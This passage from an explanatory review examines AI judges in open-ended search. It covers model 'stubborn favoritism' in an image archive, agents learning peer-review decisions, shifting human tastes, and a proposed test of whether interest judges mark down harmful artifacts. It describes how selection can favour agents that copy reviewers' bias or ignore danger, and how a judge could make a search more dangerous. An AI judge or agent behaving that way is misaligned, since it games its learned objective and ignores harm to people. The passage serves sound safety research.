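The models kept returning to the same forms, and an archive could contain dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. They also tended to build on a few favourites, even when the researchers made many of the choices random, a tendency the paper calls "stubborn favoritism". People made bigger jumps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a model's lineage reached a similar car by way of an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

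In the table below, higher numbers mean better depictions of 1,824 everyday objects, more varied images or captions, or sessions that build more evenly on many different images.

| Who made the choices | Everyday objects | Image variety | Caption variety | Evenness of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
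| Model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

The standard version produced more recognisable objects than random choice, but its images were hardly more varied. The personalities were short descriptions written by another model and added to the instructions. With 1,000 personalities, the archive came close to the human one on image variety and slightly passed it on caption variety. However, 10% to 20% of its images were noisy patterns that people could not interpret. The researchers compare these to images made to fool a classifier, so the high variety scores partly reflect a flaw in the measure.

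Memory helped only a little. Models that saw only the current images often published duplicates. Seeing one earlier step reduced the duplication, but with ten earlier steps, several archives filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models alone may not solve the problem.

Earle and colleagues conclude that some randomness, a limited memory and many personalities can make an archive look more open-ended. They call for longer runs and suggest that studies with people as judges or users could help calibrate their measures, three of which rely on models. The experiment tests only taste, because none of the choices involved harm. It shows that a search can lose variety of taste when copies of one model replace a crowd. On the original site, one prolific visitor favoured clean basic shapes while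 others preferred insects or faces, and the archive included all of these.

### Learning from past decisions

A judge can also learn directly from records of what people decided. Hyperagents did this in the paper-review task, reaching a median accuracy of 0.710 on unseen papers. An existing hand-built AI reviewer scored 0.630, which is a fairer baseline than the starting agent, which scored zero because its answers were badly formatted.

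Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe peer review as subjective, with no objective truth to check against. They say the task tests whether agents can reflect human decisions, not whether they write good reviews. The agents therefore also learn any bias in those decisions. Suppose reviewers rejected 10 good papers out of 100 because the topic was unfashionable, and judged the other 90 fairly. An agent that judged every paper fairly would score 90%, while one that copied the prejudice would score 100% and have more descendants.

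Judges with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how strict they are. According to notes that one agent kept during its run, generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly and accepted 25% of all papers, while generation 64 judged 61% correctly and accepted 53%. If these agents judged new artifacts for a search, the choice between them would greatly affect what was accepted.

Limits would be even harder to learn this way. If reviewers rejected one paper in 100 for being dangerous, an agent that ignored danger would score at most one percentage point lower. The search could easily miss such a small difference, or select the agent anyway because it had a slightly better grasp of fashion.

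### When people's tastes shift

The comparisons so far treat human preferences as fixed. Sheth and colleagues worry that long exposure to large numbers of AI-made artifacts could change what people value, so that people adapt to the system rather than the reverse. A judge and its human raters would then agree more and more, which the designers might take as a sign of success. Sheth and colleagues offer no measurements of the effect.

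Researchers could test whether a search's products change people's taste by having a panel rate a fixed set of artifacts before the products are released, then asking new panels to rate the same set later. Suppose the search favours a certain style of music, which the first panel rates 50 out of 100. Two years later, regular listeners rate it 65 and people who have never heard the search's output still rate it 50. That would suggest that listening changed the regular listeners' taste, although people who already liked the style may have been more likely to listen. Randomly assigning people to listen or not would remove that doubt.

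The method depends on finding people whose answers are really their own. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers through a crowdsourcing site for a small pilot, they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results. Researchers would also have to keep the old ratings. Ding, Zhang and colleagues' method for learning from human feedback collects new judgments as a search proceeds, which keeps the descriptor up to date but would also make it follow any shift in taste. Re-sampling can show that preferences have shifted, but people would still have to decide whether the shift is bad, since tastes also change when people discover good music.

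### Testing interest against harm

None of this evidence shows how a judge of interest treats harmful artifacts. Researchers could test it directly:

1. Write short descriptions of 200 artifacts, such as chemicals, programs and devices. Half should be harmful and half harmless, in pairs with similar subjects and novelty. Leave out any detail that would help someone make them.
2. Have one group of people rate how interesting each artifact is, another how worthwhile it is, and a third how harmful it would be.
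3. Ask the judge only how interesting each artifact is.
4. Compare its ratings with the harm ratings, among artifacts that people found equally interesting.

If the judge gives lower ratings to more harmful artifacts, its ratings reflect human limits to some extent. If harm makes no difference, the ratings don't reflect those limits, and if more harmful artifacts get higher ratings, the ratings conflict with them. A sample of 200 artifacts would usually be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.2 between harm and rating from zero. Suppose half the artifacts were harmful and a search kept the 20 that the judge ranked highest. If harm didn't affect the rankings, the search would keep about 10 harmful artifacts, the same as random choice. If it kept 15, the judge would be making the search more dangerous.

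To find the source of any sense of limits in a model, researchers could repeat the test before and after its preference and safety training, with and without a sentence about harm in the prompt. If the model marks down harmful artifacts only after the training, the training is responsible. If it does so only when the prompt mentions harm, designers should not rely on it to mark them down without that sentence. Some models may refuse to rate dangerous artifacts, and researchers should count these refusals separately, because a search needs a rule for handling unrated artifacts.

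The researchers should also run the test on artifacts from late in a real search. In the mathematics study, the models' judgments agreed with people's on human-written problems but much less on model-written ones, so a judge that marks down familiar dangers might still rate new dangers highly.
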